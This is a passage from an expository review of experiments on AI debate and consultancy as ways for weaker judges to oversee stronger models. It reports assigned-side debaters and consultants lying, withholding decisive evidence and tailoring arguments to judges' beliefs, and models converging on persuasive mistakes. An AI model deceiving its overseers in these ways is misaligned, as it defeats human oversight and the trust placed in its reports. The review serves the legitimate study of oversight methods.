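Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. The difference in text was smaller because debaters wrote more per round than consultants. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters of argument per debate and 4,000 per consultancy.

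Consultancy looks worse by score than by accuracy. Consultancy judges picked the right answer three times in four, but they lost many points by being confident when they were wrong. Their average score was below −1, which is what a judge would have scored by stopping immediately and giving each answer 50%. Debate judges were better calibrated but were still wrong 12% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure.

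The judges' 84% accuracy in debates is fairly close to the highest that could be expected. After each session, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, and they considered some of these answers arguable or plainly wrong. Michael and colleagues estimate from these ratings that a perfect judge would have matched the official answers about 92.5% of the time.

### Why judges made mistakes

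The researchers read every debate and consultancy that ended in the wrong answer, about 25 of each, and recorded what had gone wrong. They could record more than one cause for a session.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
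| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

Over half of the failed consultancies failed because the consultant withheld decisive evidence. In regular feedback sessions, judges learned to counter this, for example by asking for the lines around an earlier quote or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Dishonest consultants learned to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. That lie is much riskier in a debate, where an opponent has also read the story.

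The common mistakes in debates look easier to correct. A rule could require judges to wait for at least one reply before deciding, and more skilled honest debaters would miss less evidence. However, greater skill would also help dishonest debaters find stronger ways to mislead. The list of errors provides little evidence about this effect because it covers only the debates that the dishonest side won. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have worked.

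### What happened with weaker debaters

Human judges also heard debates and consultancies by GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023 that is now far out of date. It debated poorly, seldom engaging with its opponent's points and often repeating quotations. About 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
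| People | 84% | 74% |

More skilled arguers seem to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, because AI systems will keep getting better at arguing. Consultancy was less accurate with human consultants largely because they lied better than GPT-4. When defending a wrong answer, humans fooled judges 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one, because its lies were clumsy enough to reveal that the answer was wrong.

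But the evidence for a trend is weak. Neither GPT-4 figure differs significantly from either human figure. Even if skill had no effect on the gap between debate and consultancy, samples this small would show a change in the gap at least this large about one time in seven. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill, since GPT-4's developers had trained it to be honest and helpful. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later found a similar ten-point advantage for debate with better-prepared language models and human judges.

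### Why the third experiment succeeded

The three experiments drew on the same dataset but differed in almost everything else.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per answer | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Length of the exchange | One argument per side | An argument and a counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
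| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Who argued? | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| What was the comparison? | The story and quotes without arguments | The story and quotes without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Michael and colleagues suggest that several of these changes helped. A debater who may face another round has more reason to avoid a lie that the opponent can expose, and a judge who can ask questions can clear up confusion before reaching a verdict. In pilots without questions from the judge, debaters repeated the same points, or stopped too early because the honest debater thought the case was already obvious.

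Access to the story could matter even more. Judges who can't see the text would otherwise have to guess, so even a mediocre argument with a real quote helps them. Judges who can skim the text benefit only from arguments that add something they didn't learn by skimming. The third experiment also used a different selection of questions, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean that its judges had better help.

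The experiments made different comparisons, so their results can both be true, and it is hard to say that one succeeded where the others failed. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the evidence, while Michael and colleagues asked whether an opponent helps a judge who depends on what an adviser chooses to reveal. In the single-turn study, judges did best with quotes from both sides and no arguments. Nobody tried that condition with judges who could not see the story, so debate might have beaten consultancy mainly because two opponents quote evidence for both sides.

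Consultancy is also an easy comparison to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it a likely weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was lying and 74% of the time overall, which implies about 88% when the consultant was honest. If consultants defended the right answer six times in seven and judges were as accurate in each case, overall accuracy would be about 84%, the same as in debate.

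A real adviser might be right more often than that, or might lie precisely on the questions that matter most. Some later experiments therefore use open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses it with human participants.

In the third experiment, though, the opponent may well explain the difference. In both conditions, judges could not see the story but could ask questions and continue as long as they liked, and the advisers came from the same group of people. Consultancies ran for more rounds and included more quotes, but this evidently did not make up for the lack of an opponent with a reason to expose a lie.

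### Extra turns among crowd workers and before a judge

Cicero's workers gained more from live chats than from a single written argument, while judges in the two-turn study gained nothing from a second round. A difference between the setups partly reconciles these results. Cicero's workers could address a partner's particular mistake. The freelance writers in the two-turn study responded to each other's arguments but never learned what was confusing the judge, so the second round only gave the judge more text to read.

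The arguers' incentives also differed from those in Cicero. Cicero workers could admit a mistake without penalty, but writers defending a wrong answer could not concede, and they earned more for persuading a judge than writers defending a correct answer did. A second turn gave both writers another chance to persuade. As in Cicero, extra turns raise accuracy only if they help the side with the right answer more than the other side.

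The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment couldn't concede either, but the judges usually chose the correct answer. This suggests that debaters don't have to be sincere if they face an informed opponent and the judge can question both sides. The experiment had no debates in which people defended answers they had chosen, so it doesn't show that assigning sides is harmless.

### Does hiding the story create the advantage?

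Kenton and colleagues object that judges in these experiments are only artificially limited. A judge who can't see the story lacks information that they would understand if they could read it. The debaters need no special ability, and can supply most of the missing information by quoting the right paragraph. A person checking an advanced AI system's mathematics, however, may have every relevant page and still be unable to follow it.

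Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found that debate clearly helped most of them when they could not see the text. On tasks with no hidden text, debate gave little or no advantage over answering directly. Judges who could read the text did best.

Michael and colleagues reply that hidden information represents a gap in expertise. An AI system may know far more than any person could read, so its supervisor will depend on the evidence it selects, much as their judges depended on quotes. They consider hiding the text closer to the real problem than giving judges a short look at it, as Parrish and colleagues did. They also accept that hidden information represents only one kind of gap, and that results could differ when debaters are better at reasoning or persuasion. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk by a member of the team, repeats the caveat that the result comes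 from a single domain.

The reply is reasonable for questions that depend on finding the right evidence, such as what a long contract allows or whether medical records mention an allergy. The judge may not have time to read everything but will recognise the decisive line when someone points to it. This meets Laughlin and Ellis's condition that people must know enough to recognise a correct solution. It also helps explain why Michael and colleagues saw little of the obfuscation that defeated OpenAI's physics debates, since a debater who makes a complicated argument about a story can still lose to one plain quote.

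If the debaters reason better than the judge, the judge loses that protection, because the judge may see the decisive evidence and not understand why it is decisive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoids hidden texts partly for this reason. Its debaters have no private source to quote, and they have an advantage over the judge because they are more capable in general.

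## AI debaters and lay judges who already hold a belief

The judges at New York University had not read the story, so most had little reason to favour either answer before a debate. People who check an AI system's claims about medicine or technology often already have an opinion, and Irving and colleagues worried that these people would side with whichever debater agreed with them. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people, nearly half of whom started with a false belief about the subject, and then with language models as judges.

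### Arguing about whether supersonic airliners exist

The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as images of black holes and the laboratory production of mirror-image molecules. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that follow from them. One topic is supersonic aircraft:

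- **General belief:** the true version is that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, and the false version is that nobody has managed to do so reliably.
- **Specific statement:** the true version is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false version is that the government funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.

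Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. They wrote each turn simultaneously, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* had found that taking turns favours the second speaker. Each debater also had to keep to the general belief behind its statement, even if it knew that belief was false.

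In the debate about American policy, one debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other insisted that no such aircraft worked reliably, and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

A judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss this at once, but other judges are left with two contradictory claims they can't check, because the debaters had no shared text to quote and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had verified quotes, and the lack of them here may be one reason accuracy stayed fairly low.

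### Results for people

Each participant chose between the two general beliefs and then between the two specific statements. Most then read a debate and answered again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single model instead. Two groups also discussed the debate after giving their second answer. The published results account for 493 of the 507 participants:

| Condition | People | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
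|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |

The 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant (p = .028 after correcting for the number of tests), and consultancy produced no gain. But the people in that row started ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more mistakes to correct. The two groups that went on to a discussion first read the same kind of debate, and gained 11 and 4 points from reading it.

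Combining all three groups, 324 people in total, gives a steadier estimate. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so debate did help, but probably by about ten points.

The comparison with consultancy is less reliable. Final accuracy differs by nine points between the first two rows, which could be due to chance with groups this small. Carro and colleagues say they assigned people to claims at random, but don't say whether they did the same for conditions. Average pay also ranged from £11.48 an hour for consultancy to £16.93 for debate, and better-paid participants may have read more carefully.

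Prior beliefs made a large difference. Across the three groups combined, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% among people with a true general belief and from 28% to 44% among people with a false one. Debate helped people with false beliefs more, partly because they had more room to improve, but they were still less accurate than random guessing would have been. Each condition had only 45 to 77 people with each kind of belief, and none of the changes within a single condition was significant after correction.

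The last row of the table gives judges' accuracy on related claims, which tests whether they learned anything beyond the statement they had read about. After the debate on American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had accepted that Concorde carried passengers could work out the answer. Their accuracy was 58.4%, close to the 57.6% for judges asked about the same claim again.

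Carro and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that what people learned carried over. But 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing, and the questions after the debate were different from those before it, so they may have been easier. The true difference between the two debate conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Judges also became more confident, whether or not they had become more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. Even so, in two of the groups that read a debate, 74% of judges whose confidence was at least 75 were right, compared with about 61% of all judges. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, although about a quarter of those confident verdicts were wrong.

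### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Most participants in that experiment did not hold strong views about its topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, on which many people do hold strong views. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

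The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now far out of date, played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable and misleading web pages. Debates and consultancies each ran for three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

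| Judges | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the gaps between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Compared with the judges' first answers, debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

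The sceptics' 4.7-point gap is not significant (p = 0.2). A chart caption gives p < 0.01, but that is inconsistent with the number of sessions. The conference version of the study also covers claims about climate change. According to its abstract, mainstream judges' largest gain was 15.2 points, on COVID-19 claims.

The two groups started almost equally accurate, so the experiment provides limited evidence about correcting false beliefs. For example, a sceptic may readily accept that cloth masks work poorly, while someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the claim. The experiment tests whether people with firm opinions can judge a debate, but it doesn't compare well-informed judges with badly informed ones. By contrast, Carro and colleagues wrote their statements so that a false general belief would usually lead to a false answer, and their two groups started nearly 40 points apart.

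Rahman and colleagues also held the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and had shown more skill with arguments. Their first answers were only slightly better, but that skill matters most after a judge has heard the arguments, so it could explain part of debate's ten-point advantage.

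### An opponent mainly protects right answers

Both studies report how many judges changed their answers in each direction, which allows comparison between conditions that started at different levels of accuracy. The next table gives the share of wrong first answers that judges corrected and the share of right first answers they abandoned. The figures for Carro and colleagues' debates combine the three groups that answered the same question before and after reading.

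| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 35% | 16% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 45% | 15% |

Judges who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate did better because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. When a judge is right and the consultant is dishonest, the judge hears only the case for changing their mind, whereas in a debate someone also defends the judge's answer.

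An opponent also makes it harder to persuade judges of the truth. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a consultant who argued for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, compared with 45% in debates. But a consultant who argued against a right answer talked judges out of it 51% of the time.

As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, a more reliable consultant could have matched debate. Judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with a dishonest one. If they had reacted the same way to a consultant who was truthful in 70% of sessions, their accuracy would have been 70% (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%), the same as in debate.

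People usually have some idea of how reliable an AI system is, and this is another prior belief that can mislead them. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

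A debater that knows what the judge believes might also try to exploit it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models that could choose a side tended to pick the one the judge favoured over the one they had previously endorsed. Carro and colleagues prevented this by assigning the sides and hiding the judges' beliefs.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether giving debaters a judge's background and beliefs makes the judge less accurate when the debaters' sides are fixed. They gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also had this information and 77.3% when they didn't, so tailored arguments did not reduce accuracy. Both figures are higher than the 70.1% for human judges, perhaps because GPT-4o could already answer some of the questions without the debate.

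### Voting or talking after the debate

Several judges might correct each other's biases. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, answer alone and then join an online chat in groups of two to four. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute, following a format similar to that of Navajas and colleagues, and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Participants then answered again and did not have to agree.

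The discussion barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, with six people switching to the right answer and seven switching away from it. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

Nobody took part in an actual vote. The researchers later formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted their existing answers:

| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
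|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result for people in the study, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority. Most of the improvement in both rows came from the debate, which made the individual voters more accurate. Voting added roughly what Condorcet's jury theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time, the average after a debate. Their majority would be correct 62.8% of the time.

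The figures don't establish that voting beats discussion. The 62.2% counts individuals, while the 62.5% counts groups. The voting groups also started out less accurate and included some of the people who later joined a chat. A direct comparison would count the votes within each chat group before and after its discussion.

The stronger evidence compares the same people before and after they talked. Before the chat, they had read three rounds of argument for each side, written by a model that knew much more about the subject than they did. They had little to add and no source for checking disputed facts. Cicero's workers, by contrast, often first heard the case for the other answer during their discussion. Once judges have heard both sides, discussion among people with the same gaps in their knowledge may add little.

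Carro and colleagues formed their chat groups without looking at members' answers, so these groups do not test Cicero's method of pairing workers who disagree. If each person had an independent 63% chance of being right, about 30% of groups of three and 53% of pairs would have agreed from the start. Participants also had only one discussion, with no re-matching and no written rules like LivedIn's for settling disputes.

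Another 105 people discussed the debate with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, in effect a second debate. The increase from 54.3% to 57.1% could easily be due to chance.

The best result, 65%, is low for a method meant to supervise advanced AI. It also depends on the mix of voters, and the same debates would have produced a higher score with better-informed ones. In half of the voting groups, most members held the true general belief, and 83% of these groups reached the right answer by majority vote after the debate. In the other half, where most members held the false belief, only 42% did.

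### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, but the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading a debate and 79% afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .068). GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma was far more likely to choose the true statement when the argument for it came first.

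The researchers had each model imitate a person who holds a belief by writing a general belief, either true or false, into its instructions. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed after a debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 50% to 60%.

The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective throughout, but also to revise their belief if the arguments were strong enough. A judge who ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, which makes the models' resistance to persuasion hard to compare with people's.

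The researchers then put these judges into panels. Half of the panels had a majority that held the true belief and half had a majority that held the false one, so overall accuracy near 50% largely results from the design. Uniform panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five models and gave the judges different demographic profiles.

| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
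|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges, who had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three uniform judges | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven uniform judges | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Forcing judges to agree significantly lowered accuracy (p = .022). Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted deadlocked panels as wrong. About 16 panels deadlocked, and 24 lost a right answer during discussion, so many of the 24 may have deadlocked rather than adopted the wrong answer.

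Discussion significantly improved only the diverse panels of seven (p = .006). Diverse panels of three also improved, but not significantly after correction. Since diverse panels differed in both models and demographic profiles, the experiment can't separate their effects.

The researchers also tracked judges who were in the minority on their panel. The first column below shows the share of correct minority judges who switched to the wrong answer, and the second shows the share of mistaken minority judges who switched to the right answer.

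| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, although in panels of three this difference could be due to chance. In panels of seven, the contrast between uniform and diverse panels is much clearer (p < .001). If these rates held over repeated discussions, re-matching judges as Cicero does would tend to spread errors among copies of one model and correct answers among different models.

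Carro and colleagues tested voting only with uniform panels, not diverse ones. The majority vote was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

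## Debate between language models, compared with voting and with direct judgement

Researchers use "debate" to describe two methods involving language models. In peer discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, much as Cicero's workers do, with no assigned sides and no judge. In judged debate, models argue over an answer before a weaker model or a person, who then decides, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Both methods use more resources than the alternatives, so peer discussion is worthwhile only if it does better than a vote among the same models, and judged debate only if it does better than a judge who decides without help.

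### Models that read each other's answers

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced a form of peer discussion that many later studies have copied:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately. Their answers can differ because a model chooses its words partly at random.
2. Each copy sees the question again together with the others' answers, and writes a new answer. This step repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
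3. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

On six tasks, including choosing chess moves, groups of models that debated did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work. But a group has an advantage over one model even if its members never communicate, because a vote cancels out some random mistakes. According to Kenton and colleagues, Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which both methods used the same number of answers, and found that discussion was no better than a vote.

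### How much a vote achieves alone

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two effects separately. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven test sets, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and the quality of chatbot replies. They compared a vote on the first answers with votes after several rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers. The table gives average accuracy for two models.

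| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen and Llama both did better when voting without discussion than when voting after it. Qwen's whole deficit came from the arithmetic test set, where a vote on the first answers was right 99% of the time and a vote after two rounds of discussion was right 76% of the time. On the other six test sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% without discussion and 73.4% after two rounds. Llama was still 2.5 points better without discussion on those six.

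Groups did much worse when one central copy combined all the answers in each round. After two rounds, they were less accurate than a single copy working alone. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did equally well with voting and discussion on two of the test sets. Discussion had a small advantage in one variation, where the researchers told the copies to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On medical questions, these groups reached 84% accuracy after two rounds, compared with 82% for a vote.

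The choice of questions favoured voting, because on most of these test sets a single copy was usually right, so the majority usually was too. By contrast, Drapeau and colleagues picked LivedIn sentences that workers often got wrong, and more votes did not help on these. The averages in *Debate or Vote* don't show how discussion affected the answers to questions on which the first vote was wrong.

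### Why average belief might not rise

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem that a model's belief in the right answer is a martingale during discussion. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The model's belief may therefore rise or fall in a particular discussion, but it does not rise on average.

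In the mathematical model, each copy of the language model assigns a weight to every possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose three copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is therefore right with probability 3/5, or 60%. Their first answers can change their beliefs in four ways:

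| Copies that answer correctly | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| One | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Two | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Three | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives 60% again. The same happens with any number of copies. If *n* copies have total weight *S* each and belief *p* in the right answer, they add *n* × *p* to its weight on average, so the expected new belief is:

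(*S* × *p* + *n* × *p*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

Discussion can even make a vote less accurate. In the example, a majority of the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one round of discussion, this falls to 64.2%, because all three copies have moved in the same direction and are more likely to be wrong together.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that a copy counts the answers it reads and ignores the reasons for them, so a careful proof has no more influence than a careless guess. This rules out any advantage for the truth from the start, as in Cicero's persuasion model when correct and mistaken workers are equally persuasive. The theorem therefore describes what happens if models fail to recognise better arguments, and can't show that arguments are useless.

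The other assumption is that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read each other. It can fail in a line of three, where the middle copy reads both neighbours and each end copy reads only one. If every copy starts with a weight of 1 on each of two answers and only an end copy answers correctly, their beliefs in the correct answer become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. These average 0.38, slightly less than the middle copy's 0.4.

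Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round. Qwen's arithmetic results fit this finding poorly. A single copy was right 81% of the time, but a vote after five rounds was right only 67% of the time. The average copy could have stayed near 81% only if nearly every group that voted wrongly still contained two copies with the right answer. It is more likely that discussion made the average copy worse at arithmetic.

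The researchers then changed the procedure so that a copy permanently kept any correct answer it reached. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, compared with 77% for a vote. This method needs the answer key, so it can't work on new questions. Luck also raises its accuracy, because a copy that guesses again each round will eventually hit the right answer and keep it. In a practical version, a copy kept its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. Accuracy after two rounds was about 76%, nearly the same as for a vote without discussion.

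### Replies to the martingale result

Later papers mostly accept the theorem and look for conditions under which belief in the correct answer would rise. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that it rises if models give more weight to confident answers and if confident answers are more often right. More varied first answers also help, because they make it more likely that at least one model starts out correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise the answers they read, and shows that belief in the correct answer rises if those criticisms favour the truth on average.

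*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the theorem with one by Hu and colleagues. In theirs, expected accuracy in the next round is higher if at least one current answer strongly reflects the idea needed to solve the problem. All these results assume some advantage for the truth, which Choi and colleagues leave out. Only experiments can show whether real models have this advantage.

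The experiments so far disagree somewhat. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that real discussions can depart from a martingale, and that they gain more when the first answers include more correct proposals for others to adopt. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) found little improvement over the first vote. In all three models it tested, discussion made groups more likely to be unanimously wrong. The comparison may even have overstated the benefit of discussion, because unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common before discussion began.

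Someone who uses agreement between models as a sign of accuracy should look at the answers the models gave before reading each other's. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence, because one model's persuasive mistake can convince all the others.

### Judges who cannot see the text

In judged debate, the models' arguments are useful only if they improve the judge's decision. Khan and colleagues tested whether they do, using the same QuALITY stories as Michael and colleagues. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges could not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotes were genuine.

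| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished debate. This is surprising because Michael and colleagues had thought such questions important. Human judges' confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Those who read finished debates gave about two-thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of these verdicts were right.

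Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model choose the one most likely to convince the judge. They held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different settings. Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate.

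Greater persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy, where it helped consultants more when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues had seen only hints of this pattern. The finding supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can rely on genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also note that the models' developers had trained them to be honest, so deceptive models might behave differently.

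### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helps less when the judge has the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of their question sets, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only on the three where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not.

In the same study, models could also choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued back, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. If a judge's decisions are used for training, accepting a model's wrong answers rewards the model for giving them.

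In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who has all the information. A strong model, the proposer, solves a coding or logic problem. A copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's arguments. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline than in earlier studies.

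A June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, added mathematics problems. The table gives each judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. Accuracy alone could mislead, because if 61% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every one is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 38%.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
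|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
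| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges who say yes and no about equally often. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which showed significant gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points in the same five rows.

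Debate compares less favourably with a judge who sees only the solution. All three maths judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution, so part of debate's advantage in maths came from undoing that harm. With gpt-oss on maths, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but was no better than showing the judge only the solution. The weakest maths judge scored five points lower after a full debate than with the solution alone.

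One critique was about as useful as a full debate in most rows, so a developer who wants to label answers can usually skip the replies. When the judge was given simpler instructions, debate's advantage over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from 14 points to 7, mainly because consultancy improved.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the original study, debate helped three of the five pairs of models, and all three met this condition. In the other two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good. A critic can meet the condition even if it can't solve the problem, since all these models were better at checking solutions than at producing them.

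The judge also has to check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts on code and found that it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions failed for the same two pairs, so the study can't show which matters more.

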